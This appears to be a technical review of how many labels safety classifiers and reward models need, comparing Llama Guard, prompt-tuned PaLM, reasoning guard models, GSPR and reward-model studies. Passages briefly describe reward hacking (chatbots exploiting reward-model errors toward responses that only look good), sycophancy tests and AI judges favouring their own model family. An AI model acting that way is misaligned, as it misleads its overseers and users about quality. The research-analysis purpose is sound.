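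Meta's red team, whose members normally attack models to find weaknesses, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and three quarters of these went into training. Some categories were very small, such as suicide and self-harm, which had only 89 prompts, about 67 of them for training.

Inan and colleagues made these labels more useful by varying the policy in the input. In some examples they left out random categories the text didn't violate. In others they removed every category it did violate and changed the label to "safe". For example, a request for an illegal gun is unsafe under a policy with a weapons category, but safe under one that covers only sexual content. The model therefore has to use the policy it is given instead of memorising one rule.

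To test how well Llama Guard adapts to a new policy, researchers fine-tuned it and plain Llama 2 on 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the training data from ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 examples from real conversations between users and chatbots, with its own definition of toxicity. With 20% of the training data (at most 2,000 labels, since the 10,000 examples include the test set), Llama Guard did about as well as Llama 2 did with all of it. When both models had the same amount of data, Llama Guard did better.

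Before any training on ToxicChat, Llama Guard scored 0.626 and Llama 2 scored zero on the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve plots precision (the share of flagged texts that are violations) against recall (the share of violations that the classifier flags) as the threshold changes. Random scores give an area roughly equal to the share of violations in the test set, so zero is worse than guessing. Inan and colleagues assigned the zero because Llama 2's answers were malformed and contained neither "safe" nor "unsafe", so the score doesn't show whether Llama 2 could recognise toxic text. Comparing the probabilities Llama 2 gave to those two words would have produced a meaningful score.

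Format probably explains little of the 20% result. In the experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, and Llama 2 had thousands.

Llama Guard's earlier training on a similar task is a more likely explanation than general instruction tuning. It had already learned from 10,500 safety judgements that used the same answer words and covered related harms, so the experiment more closely resembles preference pretraining. Testing the chat version of Llama 2 as a third starting point would have helped to separate the two effects, because Meta had instruction-tuned it without these labels. Llama Guard's earlier labels also outnumber all those in ToxicChat, so a developer needs fewer labels overall only if they can download Llama Guard already trained.

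A developer can also adapt Llama Guard without training. On OpenAI's moderation test set, it scored 0.837 with its own policy in the input and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories. Adding two to four labelled examples per category to the input raised the score to 0.872, slightly higher than the 0.856 that OpenAI's moderation tool scored.

### Eighty labels and a very large base model

*Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* reports that a large enough model can learn a policy from 80 labels without instruction tuning. The Google researchers trained PaLM 62B (62 billion weights) and T5 XXL (11 billion) by prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights fixed.

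A language model first turns each token of its input into a vector. Prompt tuning puts a few extra vectors in front of these, and training adjusts only the extra ones. With ten of them, p_1 to p_10, and an input text x, the loss is

L = −log P(correct answer | p_1, …, p_10, x)

The extra vectors start as copies of the vectors for random common words, but training can move them to values that match no word. In PaLM 62B, each of the ten vectors has 8,192 entries, so training sets 81,920 numbers. One copy of the model can serve many policies, each with its own ten vectors.

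The researchers compared this with BERT-Base, an older model with about 110 million weights, which an earlier team had fine-tuned on 24,000 examples of offensive and harmless messages. The table shows F1 on three test sets. The adversarial set contains offensive messages that crowd workers wrote and an existing classifier passed as safe. In the multi-turn set, the offensive message comes at the end of a conversation.

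| Model | Labels | Standard | Adversarial | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned | 24,000 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| T5 XXL, prompt tuning | 80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| T5 XXL, prompt tuning | 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| PaLM 62B, prompt tuning | 80 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| PaLM 62B, prompt tuning | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

With 80 labels, PaLM beat BERT on two datasets and came within a point of it on the third. On a dataset of news comments, where BERT had trained on about 44,000 examples, PaLM with 80 labels did better on three of seven attributes, worse on three and equally well on one. With 2,000 labels, PaLM did better than BERT on all seven.

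The classifiers described as trained on 80 labels used up to 580, because the researchers checked the loss on 500 validation examples after each pass and kept the best version. On a smaller dataset about neutral answers to controversial questions, they trained for a fixed number of steps instead. With 80 labels, PaLM roughly matched human annotators on this dataset, although at most 70 examples were left for testing.

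T5's F1 on the adversarial set rises from 0.18 with 80 labels to 0.91 with 2,000. The researchers attribute the low scores to T5's tendency to predict the majority class when it has little data. A classifier that catches only 10% of violations, with 90% precision, has an F1 of 0.18, so the jump may not mean that T5 suddenly grasped the task.

Training time may also have played a part. Both models trained for 20 passes, but T5 used batches of 32 and PaLM batches of 4, so with 80 labels T5 took about 50 steps and PaLM 400. On the neutral-answer dataset, where both models trained for 1,000 steps, T5 with 80 labels matched PaLM on two of three attributes. The researchers suggest that this dataset may be easier or cleaner, but the equal number of steps could also explain the result. Training time can't explain everything, since T5 still scored only 0.48 on multi-turn conversations with 2,000 labels,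 or about 1,250 steps.

A larger model can therefore need far fewer labels, and perhaps less instruction tuning. The researchers left instruction-tuned models to future work, so it is unknown how much instruction tuning would have improved PaLM. Larger models also cost more to run. Google's developer guide *Agile classifiers* applies the same idea to the much smaller Gemma. With 200 examples from the ETHOS hate speech dataset, Gemma reached an F1 of 0.80.

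### Guard models that reason

Current guard models often start from an instruct checkpoint, and some write an explanation before the verdict. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, tested how many labels such a model needs. They took examples from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset of about 87,000 training examples, and used DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to write an explanation of each verdict given the correct labels. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the explanations and verdicts.

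| Training examples | Passes | Average F1 on safety benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.774 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.746 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.780 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 0.828 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.840 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.828 |
| All, with reasoning | 5 | 0.841 |
| All, without reasoning | 5 | 0.832 |

The gains stop at about 5,000 examples. With five passes, training on 500 examples left the model slightly worse than before, but with 50 passes the same 500 matched the result from 2,500. Fifty passes through 500 examples take as long as five passes through 5,000, so for equal training time, ten times as many labels added only 1.2 points. Much of the improvement in the upper half of the table therefore comes from training longer rather than from having more labels.

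Sreedhar and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that reasoning models need far fewer examples than models that answer directly. They trained the direct model only on the full WildGuardMix dataset, and it might also have levelled off at 5,000 examples. Much of the score came from the starting checkpoint. Llama Instruct scored 0.774 without any of the dataset's safety labels, and training on all of them added less than seven points.

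Training on reasoning helped more on unfamiliar policies. The CoSA benchmark has rules that can contradict ordinary safety training, such as allowing slurs in a game. Llama Instruct scored 0.822 on it before this training and 0.818 after training on all the labels without reasoning. With reasoning, it scored 0.860 after training on 500 examples and 0.882 after training on the full set. The explanations may have given the model practice in applying a policy to a case, whereas the labels alone may have taught it one fixed policy. As with ThinkPRM, though, some of the gain may come from the much larger model that wrote the explanations.

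### Choosing which examples to label

Google Research (2025) reported a 10,000-fold reduction in training data for classifiers that detect unsafe ads. According to joejoe1313's (2025) summary of *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Google replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers with 250 to 450 from experts. Over five or six rounds, the experts labelled examples close to the classifier's decision boundary, where it is least certain. A model with 3.25 billion weights trained on the expert labels agreed with the experts 55 to 65% better than one trained on the crowd labels.

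Cutting 100,000 labels to between 250 and 450 is a 220- to 400-fold reduction. The 10,000-fold figure refers to systems in production. The experiment also changed who labelled the examples and which examples they labelled. Crowd workers and experts may disagree about what the policy means, in which case a classifier trained on crowd labels would agree less with experts no matter how many labels it was trained on. Training a classifier on random examples labelled by the same experts would show how much the selection contributed.

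Sreedhar and colleagues found a much smaller gain from hard examples. They ran a trained guard model four times on each training example, and it was right all four times on 85% of them. They counted the examples it got right two or three times as difficult, added extra copies of these to the training data and trained again, which raised F1 by about 0.5%. Since they kept all the easy examples, this doesn't test whether a few hundred hard ones could replace the rest.

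If a new policy has no classifier yet, a developer could get the first scores by putting the policy in an instruct model's prompt. Those scores might help the developer choose which cases to send to an expert, so instruction tuning could indirectly reduce the number of expert labels needed.

### Classifiers that take the policy as input

*GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains one model on many policies so that it can apply a new policy given its text. The training data covers 19 taxonomies, or lists of forbidden categories, with 167 rules in total, including rules for schools and for the human resources departments of technology companies. Each training input contains a sample of rules from the relevant taxonomy, including any that the text being classified violates.

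Li and colleagues drew 80 examples per taxonomy, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write explanations for them, and kept 1,383 after filtering. These examples serve only the first of two training stages, which teaches the model the format and a style of reasoning. The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 49,000 labelled examples, with rewards for the right verdict and the right category.

The table shows average accuracy at classifying texts as safe or unsafe. "Familiar" refers to four test sets whose policies were in GSPR's training data, and "new" refers to four whose policies were not.

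| Model | Familiar policies | New policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no GSPR training | 78.3% | 86.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 1,383 examples | 81.9% | 90.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, full GSPR | 85.7% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, no GSPR training | 83.9% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, 1,383 examples | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, full GSPR | 86.4% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 84.4% | 90.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 79.7% | 89.0% |

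Training on the 1,383 examples raised the older Qwen2.5's score by more than three points and slightly lowered Qwen3's. On new policies, Qwen3 with no extra safety training came within half a point of full GSPR. It also beat Qwen3Guard, a classifier trained on 1.19 million labelled examples. For some policies, a recent instruct model may therefore match the accuracy of a specialised classifier without any labels.

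Li and colleagues used their own prompt format to test the specialised models, which may have put those models at a disadvantage. They report that Llama Guard 3 named almost no categories correctly because it could answer only in the format it was trained on.

Two of the four new test sets are also too unbalanced for accuracy to be very informative. One has 854 safe responses and 85 unsafe ones, so a classifier that flagged nothing would score 91%. Full GSPR on Qwen3 scored 92.3% on it, with an F1 of only 47%. The other set contains only unsafe prompts.

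### Rare violations and false alarms

Averages hide the false alarms that decide whether a classifier is usable. Suppose a share π of all messages violates the policy, the classifier flags a share R of the violations (its recall), and it also flags a share F of the harmless messages (its false-alarm rate). The precision is then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

When violations are rare, even a small F multiplied by a huge number of harmless messages swamps the real cases.

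Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) report rates that can be used in this formula in *Reasoning's Razor*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on safety judgements with written reasoning, then tested it on nine safety benchmarks, both with reasoning and with a direct answer. With reasoning and the usual threshold of 0.5, the model caught 76.9% of violations and raised false alarms on 15.3% of safe texts. When they raised the threshold until the false-alarm rate was at most 1%, the model caught 13.8% of violations with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

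The next table applies these rates to a million messages, of which 500 (0.05%) are violations and 999,500 are harmless. The 0.05% is the share OpenAI gives for messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

| Setting | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning, usual threshold | about 385 | about 152,900 | 0.25% |
| With reasoning, 1% false alarms | 69 | about 10,000 | 0.7% |
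| Without reasoning, 1% false alarms | 200 | about 10,000 | 2.0% |

Only one in 400 flags from the classifier in the first row would be correct on the million messages, even though it would have a precision of 83% and an F1 of 0.80 on a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts. Even the classifier in the best row would send reviewers about 50 harmless messages for every violation. A classifier with 40% recall would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% for half its flags to be correct.

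A classifier should do better than these numbers on ordinary traffic, such as recipes and homework, because safety benchmarks contain many harmless texts written to look dangerous. But its false-alarm rate would have to be far lower to compensate for violations being this rare.

The experiments on saving labels don't show how well the classifiers would do at such thresholds, because they measure F1, accuracy, agreement with experts, or areas under curves that cover every threshold. The choice of measure can also change how useful extra labels look. In Google's guide, increasing Gemma's training set from 200 examples to 800 raised F1 only from 0.80 to 0.84. But ROC-AUC, the probability that a random violation scores higher than a random harmless text, rose from 0.78 to 0.88, which means almost half the ranking errors were eliminated.

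A developer can set a classifier's threshold without labels when violations are rare. If only 0.05% of messages are violations, a threshold that flags 1% of random traffic has a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Measuring recall is harder because it requires labelled violations. With 50 of them, a recall estimate of 40% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the test could easily miss a ten-point difference in recall between classifiers trained from two starting checkpoints.

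### Why reasoning can lower recall

In experiments by Chegini and colleagues, reasoning improved accuracy but lowered recall when they allowed few false alarms. They attribute the lower recall to overconfidence. In one case, the model first gave a harmless text a 9% probability of being unsafe, then 99% by the end of its reasoning. After such reasoning, mistakes and correct verdicts both get scores close to 1, as with ThinkPRM, so no threshold can separate them. Direct answers had more moderate scores, so raising the threshold removed more mistakes.

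Fine-tuning on labels could also move accuracy and recall at 1% false alarms in opposite directions. When the model reasoned, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 2.9% but cut recall by 15.7%. When it answered directly, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 3.1% but raised recall by 8.2%. A developer who measured only accuracy would conclude that fine-tuning had not helped the direct classifier, although it had made the classifier more useful for screening rare violations.

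Asking a model to state its confidence as a number doesn't solve the problem. At a 1% false alarm rate, QwQ-32B caught 30.6% of violations when the researchers used the probabilities of its direct answers, but when they used its stated confidence, it caught 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain worked better. On ToxicChat, this raised recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%, though direct answers remained better overall.

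Reasoning sometimes improves detection at strict thresholds. On a set of questions about Covid-19, QwQ caught 70.6% of answers unsupported by a source with reasoning and 26.6% without it. Averaging each answer's scores from the two modes raised the share caught to 79.2%, but required running both.

Sreedhar and colleagues trained a model on explanations for half the examples and direct verdicts for the other half. Its direct answers reached an F1 of 0.847, compared with 0.832 for a model trained only on verdicts. Training on explanations may therefore help even if the deployed classifier gives only verdicts to save compute. Nobody has reported whether this model's direct answers also keep their recall at a 1% false alarm rate.

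### Instruction tuning after safety training

It is safer to do general instruction tuning first and train on the safety labels last. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, found that ordinary instruction tuning on harmless examples can weaken a finished guard model. The damage varied widely between the three models they studied, and its size is uncertain because they tested behaviour on only 20 harmful prompts. If a guard model needs further tuning, for example to handle medical conversations, its developer should set aside some labelled violations and measure recall again before putting it back into use.

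## What a reward model inherits from its starting checkpoint

A reward model needs fewer labels when it starts from an instruction-tuned checkpoint, because the checkpoint already contains much of what the model would otherwise have to learn from the labels. The reward model can also inherit unintended biases, such as giving higher scores to long answers or to text from its own model family. A small set of labels may not remove these biases.

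### A starting leaning and a few labels

In Bayesian statistics, an estimate combines a prior, which is what one would assume without any data, with the data. Suppose a developer wants a reward model to ignore length, so that the longer of two equally good answers wins half the time. The starting model picks the longer one 80% of the time, and this leaning is as firm as if it rested on k = 200 earlier labels. The developer adds n labels in which the longer answer wins half the time. The usual estimate is then

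share = (k × 0.8 + n × 0.5) / (k + n)

With 50 labels, the longer answer still wins 74% of the time. With 200 it wins 65%, and with 2,000 it wins 53%.

Only labels relevant to length count towards n. If 2% of the pairs compare equally good answers of different lengths, a set of 5,000 labels adds only 100 to n, and the share stays at 70%.

Real training doesn't compute this average, and nobody knows k for a real model. The description fits best when a reward model scores with its own answer words, because it then ranks responses before it has seen any labels. A new scalar head starts without a ranking, but the checkpoint's features can still favour one rule over another. Suppose the better response in every training pair is both more fluent and more faithful to the instruction. The two responses differ by 2 in the fluency feature and by 0.5 in the faithfulness feature. If the head's weights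 start at zero, a training step changes each weight in proportion to these differences. Fluency then adds 2 × 2 = 4 units to the score gap for every 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 from faithfulness. If one response in a later pair is more fluent and the other is more faithful, the head scores the fluent one higher, even though the training labels fit both rules equally well.

### "Love" and "Freedom"

The choice of model family affects a reward model's accuracy. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 chat models and found that some did up to 14% better than a Llama 3 model of similar size. But reward models with similar accuracy can favour different answers.

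*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measured such differences in ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The researchers used 54 prompts that asked for a one-word answer, half for the best thing in the world and half for the worst. The reward models scored possible answers from a list of words that psychologists use to study values. Some of these words concern agency, meaning individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and others concern communion, meaning relationships ("love", "friends"). The researchers then compared how high the two groups ranked.

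When prompted for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when they were prompted for the worst thing. Across the whole vocabulary, the ten top-scoring answers of the Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words, while those of the Llama-based models included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

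Both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma differed from those of Llama in the same way in the probabilities they gave to these words, so the difference seems to come from pretraining.

Christian and colleagues tested whether preference labels could remove the gap between Llama and Gemma reward models. They trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. With 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. In runs on another dataset with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the gap shrank substantially only after roughly 100,000 pairs. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after that much training data. A published pair of Llama and Gemma reward models kept a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training included a term that preserves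 the model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

Every run made two passes over its data, so the larger datasets also meant longer training. That probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the last two thirds of training in the run with 77,000 pairs barely changed the gap. The runs used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and training all the weights might remove more of the gap. One-word answers are also an unusual test, and agreement between two reward models doesn't prove that either matches what people want. Still, a developer with 1,000 labels has about a hundredth of the data needed here, so most leanings of this kind would probably remain.

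The leanings can then reach a chatbot by two routes. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the trained chatbot gives a response y to a prompt x the probability

π_new(y | x) = π_start(y | x) × e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z

where π_start is the chatbot before training, r is the reward, β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The chatbot's own starting checkpoint enters through π_start, and the reward model's through r.

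### Higher scores for text from the same family

*RewardBench 2* includes a test of whether reward models favour text from the model they started from. Malik and colleagues had their reward models score eight models' responses to 977 prompts. They converted the scores for each prompt into ranks because score scales differ between reward models.

The eight models may differ in quality, so a high rank for Llama's responses wouldn't be enough to show bias. The researchers therefore compared the reward models with one another. Tulu-based reward models ranked Tulu's responses higher than Llama-based and Qwen-based ones did, and the other two families showed the same pattern. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it appeared with both sets of training pairs. Training on the Tulu pairs raised the ranks of Tulu's responses further, which makes sense because some of those pairs contain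 Tulu's own text.

A reward model can favour text from related models without identifying its source. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites evidence that language models used as judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it.

Later studies of such judges disagree about how common the bias is. They tested models that judge when prompted, without a scalar head.

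- *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared 20 judges on pairs of equal quality. Eight favoured their own responses, nine favoured the other model's, and three were close to neutral.
- *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* found no detectable bonus for a judge's own text, but cites a study in which judges that never scored their own text favoured their model family by 3.4 to 8.4 points.
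- *CAREBench* (2026) looked at 7,489 child-safety verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's quality, it found that judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family.
- *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found the bias in two reasoning models built on Qwen, so reasoning before the verdict doesn't reliably remove it.

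If a reward model adds the same bonus to everything a chatbot writes, this bias cancels out when training compares the chatbot's responses with each other. It still matters when a safety classifier applies a fixed threshold, or when a developer uses a reward model to choose between responses from different chatbots.

### Whether reward models learn to value following instructions

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained reward models on one kind of example and tested them on another, for 69 combinations of training and test data. They built each model from LLaMA-30B, a base model, by adding a randomly initialized scalar head and training on about 650 examples.

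A reward model trained only on Python programming picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. If training had taught it to follow instructions in general, it should also do well when the right response is unusual. The researchers built tests for this, including one where the prompt tells the model not to answer in capitals but mentions that it would get $100 for doing so.

The table shows some of these tests. "Likelier response" is the accuracy of picking the response that the untrained LLaMA gives the higher average log-probability per token. The last column shows the accuracy LLaMA can reach when trained on suitable examples for the test.

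| Training data | Test | Accuracy | Likelier response | Trained for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Ignoring an offered reward for disobeying | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% |
| Programming | Giving a wrong answer on request | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% |
| Visual puzzles in text form | Avoiding a common human reasoning error | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100% |
| Programming | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% |
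| Visual puzzles in text form | Not mimicking the user's opinion | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% |

LLaMA could draw nearly all these distinctions when the labels required them, but it usually failed without such labels. Across all the tests, the reward models chose the response that followed the instruction 66% of the time and the response the untrained model gave a higher probability 70% of the time.

This result is odd for a random head, since reversing the training labels would reverse its scores. Clymer and colleagues considered whether the reward models had learned to favor likelier responses as a shortcut, because those were often the better ones in training. But how well this shortcut worked in training only weakly predicted how often the reward models repeated the untrained model's mistakes. They suggest instead that features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable tone,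 are easier to learn. They call their evidence weak, but the explanation fits the example of fluency and faithfulness. Larger models did better on unrelated tasks such as history, but on average no better on the tests designed to expose misunderstandings.

A simpler training method helped somewhat. It averages some of the model's internal vectors for good responses, subtracts the average for bad ones, and scores new responses by how closely their vectors align with the difference. On 15 hard tests, its average gain over picking the likelier response was 12%, compared with 4% for ordinary fine-tuning and a ceiling of 48%. On data like the training examples, it scored 86% and fine-tuning scored 94%, so a developer who tested only on held-out data of that kind would have chosen fine-tuning, despite its smaller gain on the hard tests. The simpler method was still near or below chance on six of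 the 15 tests.

GENIES did not include an instruction-tuned starting model, which might have done better. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) gives some reason to think so. Its classifiers learned the task from the training data and relied too little on the prompt. After training on cyberattacks, a classifier also flagged chemical harms and misinformation. When another classifier, trained to detect harm, was asked whether the user was French, it still answered yes for harmful texts. Instruction training after the classifier training largely fixed both problems and only slightly lowered accuracy on the original task. Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, found that such later tuning can weaken a guard model.

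### More varied labels

A few well-chosen labels can sometimes determine which rule a reward model learns. When Clymer and colleagues replaced 6 of the 650 training examples with examples of the kind being tested, accuracy changed completely on many tests, including one about mimicking the user's opinion.

A preference for short responses was much harder to correct in one case, where the better response was always shorter in the training data and always longer in the test. The reward model kept choosing short responses even when 10% of its training examples, about 65, contradicted the rule. The researchers suggest that it may have memorised the exceptions instead of giving up the rule.

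Developers can also make such exceptions deliberately. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) exaggerates one unwanted feature of an answer, for example by padding it with redundant phrases, and adds training pairs in which the exaggerated version is the worse response. In the formula, padded examples raise the number of labels that bear on length without the developer having to collect thousands of ordinary ones. The developer has to know about the leaning first, which is easy for length and much harder for something like agency and communion.

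Training a reward model on responses from several AI models helps it judge responses from new models, but not necessarily responses on new subjects. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trains a reward model to predict whether an AI agent will succeed at a task. Adding a second agent's attempts at the same tasks raised its score on an unseen agent from 0.795 to 0.835, close to the 0.86 it reached on agents from the training data. On unseen benchmarks, it did no better than an untrained model, however many benchmarks it had trained on. Similarly, the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on mathematics also worked for physics and chemistry but did much worse on psychology and history. A developer writing a safety policy should therefore label responses from several chatbots and across the subjects the policy covers.

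### A high benchmark score and a poor chatbot

The starting checkpoint can also affect how useful a reward model is for training a particular chatbot. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. They also used the reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from the same chatbot, which involves no training.

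The table compares reward models that made one pass through their data at the same learning rate. Where several runs shared a set-up, it shows the one with the highest benchmark score.

| Reward model's start | Preference pairs | *RewardBench 2* score | Best of 16 | Chatbot after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
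| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The Llama-based reward models had higher benchmark scores and were better at choosing among finished responses, but they were much worse as training signals. The one with the highest benchmark score improved the chatbot by only 0.4 points, while a Tulu-based reward model that scored just 49.8 on the benchmark brought the chatbot's score to 60.2.

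Tulu and Llama Instruct both come from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, so a difference in post-training alone was enough to cause trouble. But only three runs used a Llama-based reward model, and the researchers left out other model families because their tokenizers differ. The gap remained when they repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting chatbot, so the strength of that penalty doesn't explain it.

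Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a checkpoint from their own chatbot's lineage. This could require more labels if another lineage offers a better starting point. The chatbot and the reward model may also share a bias, which the reward model would be poorly suited to correct.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

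*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. The algorithm makes a response more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average for that prompt. If the chatbot's usual responses all get almost the same reward, training changes the chatbot very little.

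They measure the distances with the reward variance for a prompt:

Var(r) = ½ × E[(r(y) − r(y′))²]

where y and y′ are two responses drawn independently from the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gives three responses with equal probability. One reward model scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both have the right order and are perfectly accurate, but the variance is about 0.107 for one and 0.000067 for the other, a ratio of 1,600.

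Razin and colleagues proved that raising the average reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to Var(r)^(−1/3), with the variance averaged over the training prompts. In the example, this minimum is about 12 times longer for the reward model with the closely spaced scores. Multiplying all its scores by 40 would remove the difference, so reward models can be compared fairly only on a common scale. Even on that scale, a reward model can have low variance if it gives similar scores to the responses the chatbot usually writes, even if it separates the ones it rarely writes.

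The variance therefore depends on the chatbot as well as the reward model. Razin and colleagues also proved that the better of two reward models for training one chatbot can be the worse one for training another. Their proofs of these comparisons use a simplified chatbot with a separate adjustable number for each response, so they ran experiments as well.

The researchers trained five reward models for a chatbot with 2.8 billion weights, varying how many of the training pairs consisted of the chatbot's own responses. A strong existing reward model labelled all the pairs in place of humans. The researchers made a sixth reward model by compressing the true rewards into a narrower range without changing their order.

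| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the chatbot's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chatbot's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half its own responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None of its own responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True rewards, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the chatbot much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the chatbot's responses. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only about six reward models, one of which was built to demonstrate the effect, so the negative correlation may not hold in general.

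Accuracy still matters, particularly in long training. A reward model with high variance and many errors quickly pushes the chatbot towards responses that only look good. In a test of four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own reward, but not in the true reward. When a developer only picks the best of several finished responses, the distances between scores don't matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

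Llama-based reward models showed the same contrast, as they were good at picking responses but poor at training a chatbot. Low variance in their scores for Tulu's responses would explain this, but Malik and colleagues don't report the variance. For a developer with few labels, the experiment by Razin and colleagues suggests using a good share of them on responses from the chatbot that the reward model will train. Using only such responses lowered accuracy on other text by 13 points.

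### Averaging several reward models

Researchers have mostly proposed averaging several reward models to stop a chatbot from exploiting the errors of one. Razin and colleagues point out that it can also make very low variance less likely. If two reward models on a common scale have variances v_1 and v_2 and covariance c, their average has variance

(v_1 + v_2 + 2c) / 4

If one reward model's scores have a variance of 0.4 and another model gives every response the same score, the average of the two has a variance of 0.1. The chatbot gets a usable signal, but a weaker one than the first model would give alone.

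Averaging reward models reduces an inherited leaning only if the models lean in different directions. A Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model might partly cancel each other's leanings on agency and communion. Averaging a Gemma-based model with other Gemma-based models trained on the same labels would leave the leaning unchanged. Adding a Qwen-based model could make it worse, because Christian and colleagues found that Qwen leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did.
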